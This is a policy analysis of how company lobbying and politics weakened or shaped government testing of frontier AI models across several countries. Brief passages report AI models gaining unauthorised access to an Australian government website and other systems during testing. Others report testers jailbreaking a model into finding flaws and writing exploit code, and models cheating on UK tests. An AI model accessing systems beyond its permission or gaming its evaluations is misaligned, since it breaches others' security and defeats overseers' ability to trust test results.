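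The case for relying on existing laws is weakest for frontier models. Australian consumer law can punish a company for selling a defective product, and privacy law can punish one for misusing personal data. Neither law requires a developer to test before release whether its model can break into a power company's network, a gap that a review would probably have found quickly.

### What the Australian institute can require

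A week before the plan came out, the government announced that an Australian AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding, would start work in early 2026. The institute will monitor and test advanced AI, advise regulators and ministers on risks, and work with similar institutes abroad. The announcement gave it no power to demand an unreleased model, require a developer to run a test or delay a launch.

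Australia's institute can examine models that are already public and ask developers for earlier access. It has less to bargain with than UK AISI, which has far more money and a three-year record of finding problems that developers want to fix. If the US government can interrupt Britain's access with a request, Australia's access is unlikely to be more secure.

In September 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website. The government said it knew of no access to personal medical records. The model reportedly reached the site during testing, so the guardrails might not have prevented the breach even if they had been in force. Requiring tests before Australians use a model does little to stop it from escaping during a test in another country.

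## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table covers 12 decisions that weakened, delayed or hid a plan for testing or checking frontier models. The last column grades the evidence that companies influenced each decision. "Strong" means a company made a specific request, the change closely matched it, and no other explanation fits as well. "Moderate" means companies asked for something similar, but another cause may have mattered as much. "Weak" means only a motive or an opportunity is on record, or another cause is enough to explain the decision.

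| Case | Proposed | Lost | Documented company action | Official reason | Strongest rival explanation | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023–2025 | Compulsory reports on developers' own tests | The duty | A trade group and investors attacked the order | It hindered innovation | Trump promised repeal before the investors backed him | Weak |
| Trump's order, 2026 | Voluntary review of up to 90 days | 60 of the 90 days | Industry officials asked for 14 days; David Sacks phoned Trump | Protecting the lead over China | Officials may have found 90 days impractical | Moderate |
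| CAISI's public reports, 2026 | Continued publication | Most publication after June | None on record | Reports might help attackers | The official reason, or rivalry between agencies | None |
| Framework of August 2026 | A voluntary testing scheme | Public rules; coverage of open-weight models | Nvidia's chief executive met Trump just before the deadline | None given in detail | Security; open models were still well behind | Weak |
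| White House accord, 2026 | Anthropic's plan for compulsory outside testing | Compulsion; outside tests of models | Three developers were already discussing standards | Companies should police themselves | Trump's dislike of regulation | Weak |
| SB 1047 amendments, 2024 | Duties California could enforce before any harm | Most penalties before harm; criminal penalties | Anthropic sent a detailed list of changes | The requests were reasonable | Other critics wanted similar changes | Strong |
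| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | Tests, audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | The whole bill | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it | It ignored smaller models and how people use AI | Democrats in Congress also objected | Moderate |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | A ban on unreasonably risky releases; repeatable test records | Both | Trade groups asked for a veto | Consistency with California | Trump's attack on differing state laws | Moderate |
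| EU AI Act, 2023 | Binding duties for all foundation models | Most duties for smaller models; mention of independent experts | Aleph Alpha lobbied German ministers; Microsoft asked to remove the experts | Three governments opposed "un-tested norms" | Governments wanted domestic developers to succeed | Moderate |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Compulsory assessment of discrimination | The compulsion | Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording | Drafters cited difficult trade-offs in general | The Act's narrow definition of systemic risk | Moderate |
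| UK testing law, 2024–2026 | Legal force for voluntary testing agreements | No bill by November 2026 | Developers preferred voluntary testing | A broader bill would be better | Ministers wanted to align with Washington | Weak |
| Australia's guardrails, 2024–2025 | Ten mandatory rules | The legal force of all ten | Business groups argued for existing law | Existing laws were a strong foundation | The Productivity Commission's advice; a new minister | Moderate |

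The SB 1047 amendments get the only "strong" grade because three records are consistent: Anthropic's dated letter, the bill's text before and after, and Scott Wiener's statement that he had addressed the company's main concerns. Of the 13 requests compared earlier, legislators granted five, partly granted three and refused or mostly refused five. The refusals also strengthen the evidence, because if legislators had granted every request, we might suspect that Anthropic had listed changes it knew were coming.

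The evidence of industry influence is weakest for the halt to CAISI's reports. No company is on record asking for it, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. But conversations with White House officials are private, so the lack of a documented request is weaker evidence that none was made than it would be in California, where the legislature publishes successive versions of a bill. The grades therefore depend partly on how good the records are. Companies may have had more influence in London or Washington than in Sacramento without leaving evidence of it.

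### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues studied influence on US AI policy as a whole rather than on single decisions. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it | How it works |
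|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, formally or at social events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and computing power shape what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold information or release only what helps them |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
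| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content or host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies give money, or favours such as speaking invitations |

Agenda-setting fits some of the later cases well. Interviewees worried that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's, would become the starting point for regulation. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require large developers to write and follow safety plans, which several companies were already doing. But legislators may have copied the companies because they had few other examples to work from.

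The counts measure how many experts were concerned about a channel, not how much it changed policy. Ten interviewees could mention academic capture even if it had never altered a law, and a single private phone call could decide a case. The sample was not random, and the researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. All but one of the decisions in the first table came after the interviews. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

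### Do companies get what they ask for?

Newer studies cover more material but still don't answer this question for AI testing. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, compares AI companies with industries such as tobacco and oil. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large global AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles record the tactics that journalists noticed. They can show that a tactic is common, but not that a rule would have been stricter without it.

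Research on other federal rules, which Tran and colleagues review, is divided. Early studies found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence. Later work by Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had more influence on final rules than other commenters. Studies that use software to compare thousands of comments with the final rules have found weak associations at best.

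Nobody seems to have made this comparison for frontier AI testing. A researcher could do it by listing what companies and other groups requested before each draft changed, then checking whose requests succeeded more often. Including other groups is essential because a company's success rate alone does not show special influence. Legislators fully granted 38% of Anthropic's 13 requests on SB 1047, but they might have granted the same share of safety groups' requests.

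### Lobbying totals and what they leave out

Companies disclose their US federal lobbying costs every quarter. The table's figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and Meta's comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Google's comes from a list by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), and Andreessen Horowitz's from Axios (2025). The Google and Andreessen Horowitz figures are for earlier quarters than the others.

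| Organisation | Quarter | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | January–March 2026 | $4.1 million |
| Nvidia | July–September 2026 | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | April–June 2025 | $790,000 |

Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending grew almost sixfold in 18 months, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Meta's quarterly spending at the end of that 18-month period had barely changed from a year earlier, when it was $5.8 million according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

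Even the totals are uncertain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the US watchdog group POGO, gives about $7.5 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together, but the three figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a tax-law definition while the other two used the lobbying law's definition. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't obviously explain a gap of $1.7 million.

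The lobbying totals don't show how much a company spent on AI testing or what position it took. Meta, for example, also lobbies on content moderation, taxes and online safety. OpenAI's third-quarter filing lists cyber assessments of frontier models and safety oversight, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), but a list of subjects doesn't show whether the company wanted stricter or lighter assessments. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

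Federal lobbying totals also exclude state lobbying and campaign money, such as the $65 million that Meta set aside for state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* puts the firm's political donations for 2026 at $115.5 million or more, about 36 times what a year of lobbying would cost it at the rate in the table. Much of that money went to cryptocurrency causes.

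Two of the best-documented interventions probably don't appear in these totals. Anthropic sent its SB 1047 letter to a state legislator, and Sacks got Trump's signing ceremony cancelled by phone.

For the EU, Wei and colleagues cite meetings rather than money. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission were with industry. An earlier count by Corporate Europe Observatory for the same year found 84 of 97 (87%), so the share depends on which meetings are included. Neither count covers national governments, where Mistral and Aleph Alpha did much of their lobbying.

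### Companies on different sides

A researcher told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to industry when companies seem to agree with each other. When large developers disagree, legislators can cite one developer's position against another's, as they could in Illinois over audits.

A bill can still fail when the industry is divided. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Elon Musk backed it and Anthropic leaned towards it. A testing requirement can also survive without such a division, as when the EU kept its evaluation duty although much of the industry and three large governments opposed it.

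The developers may also become less divided. Infobae reports that in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Companies might need that protection to warn each other about a dangerous flaw or run a joint testing body. But regular meetings on safety would also make it easier for companies to agree on what to ask governments for.

### What survived in the states and in Washington

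In US states, disclosure requirements survived more often than testing requirements. New York's final RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both require safety plans and incident reports, but neither includes the earlier bills' bans on releasing unreasonably risky models.

Cost and control probably explain most of this. A company that already publishes a safety plan can comply with a disclosure law cheaply, and no official can use the plan to stop a launch. A disclosure law is also easier for a state to administer. An office with a few staff can collect reports, but it would need specialists and a defensible standard to decide that Heron, the invented model from earlier, was too dangerous to release.

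The federal government did nearly the opposite. It ended Biden's requirement that AI developers report to the government but kept voluntary testing, and the public saw few of the results. Federal officials valued knowing early what a model could do, and the security agencies had reasons to keep that knowledge secret. State legislators had no comparable use for secret test results.

Disclosure is therefore not always easier for a government to keep. The EU fits neither pattern, because it kept a legal duty to evaluate models.

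### When incidents reopen the question

Mythos reopened the question of federal testing 15 months after Trump had seemed to settle it by cancelling Biden's order. Break-ins by developers' own models then prompted the promise in the September accord to stop models from hacking other systems.

Incidents also lead to more lobbying. The government's move against Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 made federal rules on releasing new models one of the main subjects for AI lobbyists, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies were trying to win government support for their industry as much as to deter regulation.

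Alarm over an incident has more often produced voluntary schemes than binding ones. Trump's June order and the accord both came quickly, and neither requires developers to submit to testing. Illinois did pass a law requiring audits after Mythos, but its legislators already had California's law to build on. In Britain, work on compulsory testing lapsed in the last months of Keir Starmer's government, around the time Mythos was causing alarm in Washington. An incident may put testing back on the agenda, but passing a binding law still requires a prepared bill and enough votes.

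### Do safety-minded companies want to burden their rivals?

In October 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was alleging capture as George Stigler described it, in which an established company uses rules against newcomers.

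Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei published a long statement rebutting what he called "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies (Fortune, 2025). Sacks was still making the charge on a podcast in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

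Concern about regulatory capture is reasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that legislators who hurry to regulate technology may expose the public to capture, because the dominant companies that supply the expertise have their own interests. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. The paper opposes a central AI regulator, so this observation works against its own case. The idea that companies use AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. One economist thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

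People who accuse others of capture can have motives too. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a forum post, describes how an industry can warn of capture to block regulation. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture firms often invest in start-ups that would rather avoid new rules. But his interests don't show that he is wrong, any more than Anthropic's interests show that it is insincere.

The size of the companies a law covers is better evidence. If a yearly audit cost $3 million, a developer with $600 million in revenue would spend 0.5% of its revenue on it. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 15%, which could ruin the company. But the Illinois audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the start-up would pay nothing. If Anthropic wanted to use audits against start-ups, it would have to push for a much lower threshold.

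Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is evidence against the claim that it wants rules because they hurt start-ups. In 2024 it asked California to cover fewer retrained models, which would have spared some smaller developers, and to weaken enforcement for everyone. Sacks could still argue that start-ups suffer indirectly, for example if strict rules discourage larger companies from releasing the open-weight models that start-ups build on. That would be a drawback of the rules, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic wanted them for that reason.

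A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a version of the charge that fits the record better: large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend money to catch up. Anthropic already had a published safety plan when it endorsed laws that require one. The companies that would have to spend more are large developers with weaker practices, not start-ups. But a safety law is supposed to make careless developers do what careful ones already do, so such a law could give Anthropic an advantage and also benefit the public.

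To tell the motives apart, we would need to see what a company does when safety and its own advantage conflict. It might support a test that its own model is more likely to fail than its rivals' are, or accept a rule that protects the public equally well but costs its rivals less. Amodei's June 2026 proposal to let the government block dangerous releases is some evidence of sincerity, because it put his own company's products at risk.

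Companies' private requests would reveal more about their motives than their public endorsements. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that AI safety standards were among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on that spring. The wording Anthropic asked for, especially on who must comply and what they must do, would be better evidence of its motives than its arguments with Sacks.

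## What voluntary and mandatory testing each deliver

Voluntary agreements have produced nearly all the known government testing of unreleased frontier models. Most laws passed so far require developers to write safety plans, publish reports or evaluate their own models. But a law can bind a developer that refuses to cooperate, which a voluntary agreement can't.

| | Voluntary testing | Mandatory testing |
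|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that agree; CAISI had only two until 2026 | Every developer above the law's threshold |
| Depth of access | Whatever the developer offers | Whatever the law specifies, which may be vague |
| Speed | Testing can start once both sides sign | Often slow: Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028 |
| Publication | The government, tester or developer can withhold results | The law can require it, usually with redactions |
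| Bad result | The developer decides what to do | Fines, a recall or a ban, if the law provides for them |
| Change of government | Either side can walk away | A statute lasts until legislators change it |

Mandatory oversight doesn't always give deeper access to models than voluntary testing. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, though no law requires it. The Illinois auditor has legal backing but only checks whether a company follows its own plan, so it may never test a model.

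Whether a regime survives an election depends heavily on its legal basis. Biden's reporting duty was compulsory, but it rested on an executive order and ended on Trump's first day. The voluntary agreements lasted longer, and UK AISI has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. Voluntary policy can also change without an election. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Trump administration went from ordering an end to Biden's measures in January 2025 to introducing its own voluntary review 17 months later. Legislators can also weaken a statute, as the EU did when it delayed its rules for high-risk uses, but they have to do it in public.

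### How well companies kept their promises

The best evidence on voluntary commitments is about the ones companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the seven original signatories and nine companies that joined later.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers. Two of them independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

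The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple, which joined only in July 2024, came last with 13%.

Companies did worse on testing than the averages suggest. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the dangers named in the commitments. They were also the only two credited with sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

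Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the paper's other details. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the other two that scored above zero could only have met one each, which makes 8 of a possible 48 points, or about 17%.

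A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since it has good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. Other scores were too high. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got the points without doing anything.

The scores also can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, since some may already have been doing what they promised. Wang and colleagues blame the scheme's design, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept their word. They suggest companies could publish a report six months after signing. The White House accord of September 2026 also has no way to monitor compliance.

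### What UK AISI's tests found

UK AISI's work shows what voluntary testing can achieve when developers cooperate. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had mostly shared the results within government and with the companies. It had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although the best were taking much more effort to defeat.

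Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got past some of the model's safeguards within hours and made further progress over the next two days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The institute has also reported in its posts that models' hacking abilities were growing faster than it had predicted from earlier trends.

These findings help developers fix problems, but they are less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because nobody had agreed in advance what result would be bad enough to stop a launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now. Anthropic chose this standard itself, though it may well be a sensible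 one.

### When two companies will both test

Suppose Northlight, the invented developer from earlier, and a rival called Calder are about to release similar models. If neither tests thoroughly, each expects to earn $100 million. A thorough test delays a company's release by 30 days and costs it $10 million in lost sales and staff time. It also saves an average of $30 million by catching faults that would otherwise lead to repairs, lawsuits and lost customers.

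If only one company tests, its rival reaches customers first, and the company that tested loses another $50 million in sales. The rival gains $10 million of that, and other developers gain the rest.

| Earnings in millions | Calder tests | Calder doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Northlight tests | Northlight $120, Calder $120 | Northlight $70, Calder $110 |
| Northlight doesn't test | Northlight $110, Calder $70 | Northlight $100, Calder $100 |

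Northlight earns more by testing if Calder tests too ($120 million against $110 million), but earns more by skipping the test if Calder skips it ($100 million against $70 million). Both companies earn the most when both test, but neither wants to be the only one testing.

Northlight's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks Calder is to test. If it puts that probability at *p*, it can expect 70 + 50*p* from testing and 100 + 10*p* from not testing. Testing is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.75. With these numbers, a voluntary agreement could work as long as an outsider confirmed that both companies were keeping it, because neither would gain by breaking it. A law would mainly help by making each company confident that the other would test.

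A voluntary agreement won't hold if there is more to gain from going first. Suppose the company that skips the test gains $30 million of its rival's lost sales instead of $10 million. Calder would then earn $130 million by skipping while Northlight tests, compared with $120 million if both test. Each company does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and earn $100 million.

A legal penalty can change that choice if it is large enough. An expected penalty of more than $30 million would make testing the better option even for a company whose rival skips it. A fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's SB 53, would be too small to change the choice. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum, would be $60 million for a company with a turnover of $2 billion. But if the company thought it had only a one-in-four chance of being punished, the expected fine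 would be $15 million, which is enough to keep Northlight testing while Calder does, but not if Calder skips testing.

Customers can have the same effect as a fine. If hospitals and banks that bring each company $35 million refused to buy an untested model, both companies would test even without a law. But customers would need to know how good a test was, and most would struggle to tell a five-day hacking test from a thorough one. They would also need to care about the danger. A bank will avoid a model that leaks the bank's data, but may not ask whether the model helps criminals attack somebody else.

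The White House scores fit this explanation. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only two showed that their red-teaming covered every listed danger.

The example leaves out harm from accidents to people who aren't customers. If skipping the tests caused an average of $200 million of such harm, the public would have reason to require testing even if both companies preferred not to test. But a national law works less well if Calder is abroad and doesn't sell in the country, because only Northlight would then have to test.

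### How Anthropic lost two models without a testing law

A government can also use other powers to make a developer comply. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

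Three days later, after Anthropic refused to withdraw the models voluntarily, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either one. Anthropic cut off all users to comply. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

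Reuters reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reports that Lutnick cited laws about that kind of risk but gave no other basis for the restrictions (Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Anthropic's understanding was that officials were worried about a jailbreak.

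Amazon researchers had used that jailbreak to make Fable 5 find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

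This suggests that the order was out of proportion to the jailbreak. Officials still had some reason for concern, because only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities, and UK AISI's testers had made progress against those safeguards. If officials had waited for proof of a universal jailbreak, they might have learned of it from an attack.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how most customers use AI models. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it.

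Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also promised officials more early access to its most capable models, and computing power for government testing, although some of this continued earlier work. The company added a safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests.

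In a post quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Claude Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which includes a clause against reading its testing section as a licensing requirement. The Commerce Department used a different law to much the same effect as a licensing requirement, because Fable 5 stayed off the market until officials approved it.

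### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI's experience was milder. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, as OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains. The group started with 20 partners, whose names the government had approved, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*. The general release followed about two weeks later.

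OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but was the best way to reach a wider release soon. The company could legally have said no, but Anthropic's models had been off the market for two weeks by then, so OpenAI had a clear example of what might happen if it refused.

Government contracts can add to the pressure. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) warns that voluntary review may become an unofficial requirement for companies that work with federal agencies. Klare notes that a presidential memorandum of 6 June lets the government end contracts with technology suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. The memorandum concerns national security work, and nobody has reported its use against a developer that declined testing. Still, a developer with large federal contracts would have to consider that possibility.

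### The Brennan Center's criticism

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, raises three problems with this approach in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

It raises three concerns. The first is who will do the testing, since the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible, had lost a third of its staff, and the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead. The second is who decides if officials and a developer still disagree after 30 days. On paper, the developer is free to release the model, but it may fear retaliation. The third is that people close to Trump, including David Sacks and industry donors, can appeal to him directly.

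The Fable 5 order supports the second criticism particularly well. The Commerce Department acted before the classified testing process existed, so Anthropic had no standard to meet beforehand.

A law can allow for emergencies and still limit the government's power, as the FRONTIER Act would. The government could defend its order on the grounds that it took effect at once, when a proper process might have taken months, but such a law would also let it act quickly. The Brennan Center wants Congress to go further and fund an independent testing authority, which might also have the power to license models.

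### Objections to compulsory testing

Some opponents of a mandate argue that the tests aren't good enough yet. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes a recent example, in which UK AISI found that models broke the rules of its tests. UK AISI says its manual reviews have caught the cheating so far but may not keep up as models improve.

The industry also has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale. If the government adopts the scale, these companies will have written much of the standard for when the government should act against them.

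These technical problems are good reasons not to write a pass mark into law, especially one that triggers a ban. They are weaker reasons against requiring access to models, because voluntary tests have the same problems. A law could give a public tester 30 days with each model and let the tester choose and improve its own methods.

Rules can also go out of date. UK AISI found that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. If it doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years, which is about how long a law might take to pass and come into force. To keep up, legislators can put the duty to test in the statute and let an agency change the thresholds and methods. The agency should be able to tighten them as well as loosen them, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't allow for its thresholds. But companies can then lobby the agency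 over technical details that few other people follow.

A delay may hurt small companies more than a fee. A developer with one product and six months of cash would spend a sixth of its money waiting out a 30-day review, while a large rival could keep selling its older models. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold spares small developers, but a dangerous model from one of them would go untested. It might be better to test any model with dangerous capabilities, charge small developers nothing, and end the waiting period on a fixed date even if testing is unfinished.

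Regulatory capture is a harder objection to answer, because companies have more reason to influence an agency that can delay their products than an institute that can only offer advice. But under a voluntary scheme, companies already control the tester's access, so they may not need to capture the tester. A mandate can reduce the tester's dependence on companies for access, but only if the testers are independent of the developer.

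### What happened with Boeing

Aviation shows how a compulsory system can fail on that point. American law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but lets the agency delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. For the Boeing 737 MAX, employees whom Boeing paid and managed carried out many of the checks on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had too few engineers to do all the checks itself, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. Governments that want to test frontier AI are in a similar position.

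Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a bad sensor reading made flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA.

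The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. It also obtained a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did FAA work said they perceived undue pressure. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

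The FAA had clear legal authority over Boeing throughout, but it lacked information and staff who could check the company's claims independently. The equivalent for Northlight would be a law that required a 30-day test of Heron but let Northlight's own engineers run it and decide what to tell the government.

After the crashes, the FAA used its legal authority to ground the aircraft for 20 months, although it acted later than many foreign regulators. It also required Boeing to change the software before the aircraft could fly again. A tester in a voluntary scheme can't do either. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to individually approve the company employees who do its work, and barred company managers from interfering with them.

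### Safeguards against capture

Stopping developers from choosing their own assessors is probably the most valuable safeguard. An assessor that wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient, as with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. A public body could assign approved firms by rotation or at random, and let Northlight object only to a specific conflict of interest. This would be difficult at first because few firms can test a frontier model, and many of them already have ties to developers.

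Assessors also need money that developers can't withhold. It could come from taxes or a compulsory levy on developers, much as FINRA's members pay for their own supervision. A 0.1% levy on combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's budget. Tax funding makes assessors less dependent on the industry, but legislators can cut it. With a levy, the law should fix the rate so that companies can't bargain over it each year.

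Publication by default would make a weak test easier to spot. The tester would publish a report within a set time, leaving out only details it could justify withholding, such as instructions that would help an attacker. Even a short notice giving the version tested, the number of days and the level of access would let the public see that Northlight's claim of a government test rested on five days' work. UK AISI shared most of its early results privately, which suggests that even a capable tester won't always publish voluntarily.

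Officials should also publish companies' comments on draft rules and test methods, along with their replies. This would cost little and be useful. Anthropic's letter on California's SB 1047, for example, made it possible to check which of the company's requests succeeded. The rule would need to cover meetings and phone calls, or companies would stop putting requests in writing. Officials could still fail to log a call, but they would be breaking the rule.

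Limits on staff moving between the tester and the industry are the hardest to get right. A strict ban would shut out many of the people who know how to do the work, such as Collin Burns, who was CAISI's director for four days. A narrower rule could require new staff to sell their shares and keep them away from their former employer's models for a year. It could also bar them, for a year after they leave, from working for any company whose models they had tested. The tester would probably have to pay more to recruit people on those terms.

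These safeguards deal mainly with pressure from companies. They would do much less to stop a president from ordering a tester to keep quiet or firing its director. Congress could give the director a fixed term and allow removal only for misconduct, but the Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission suggests that courts might not uphold such protection.
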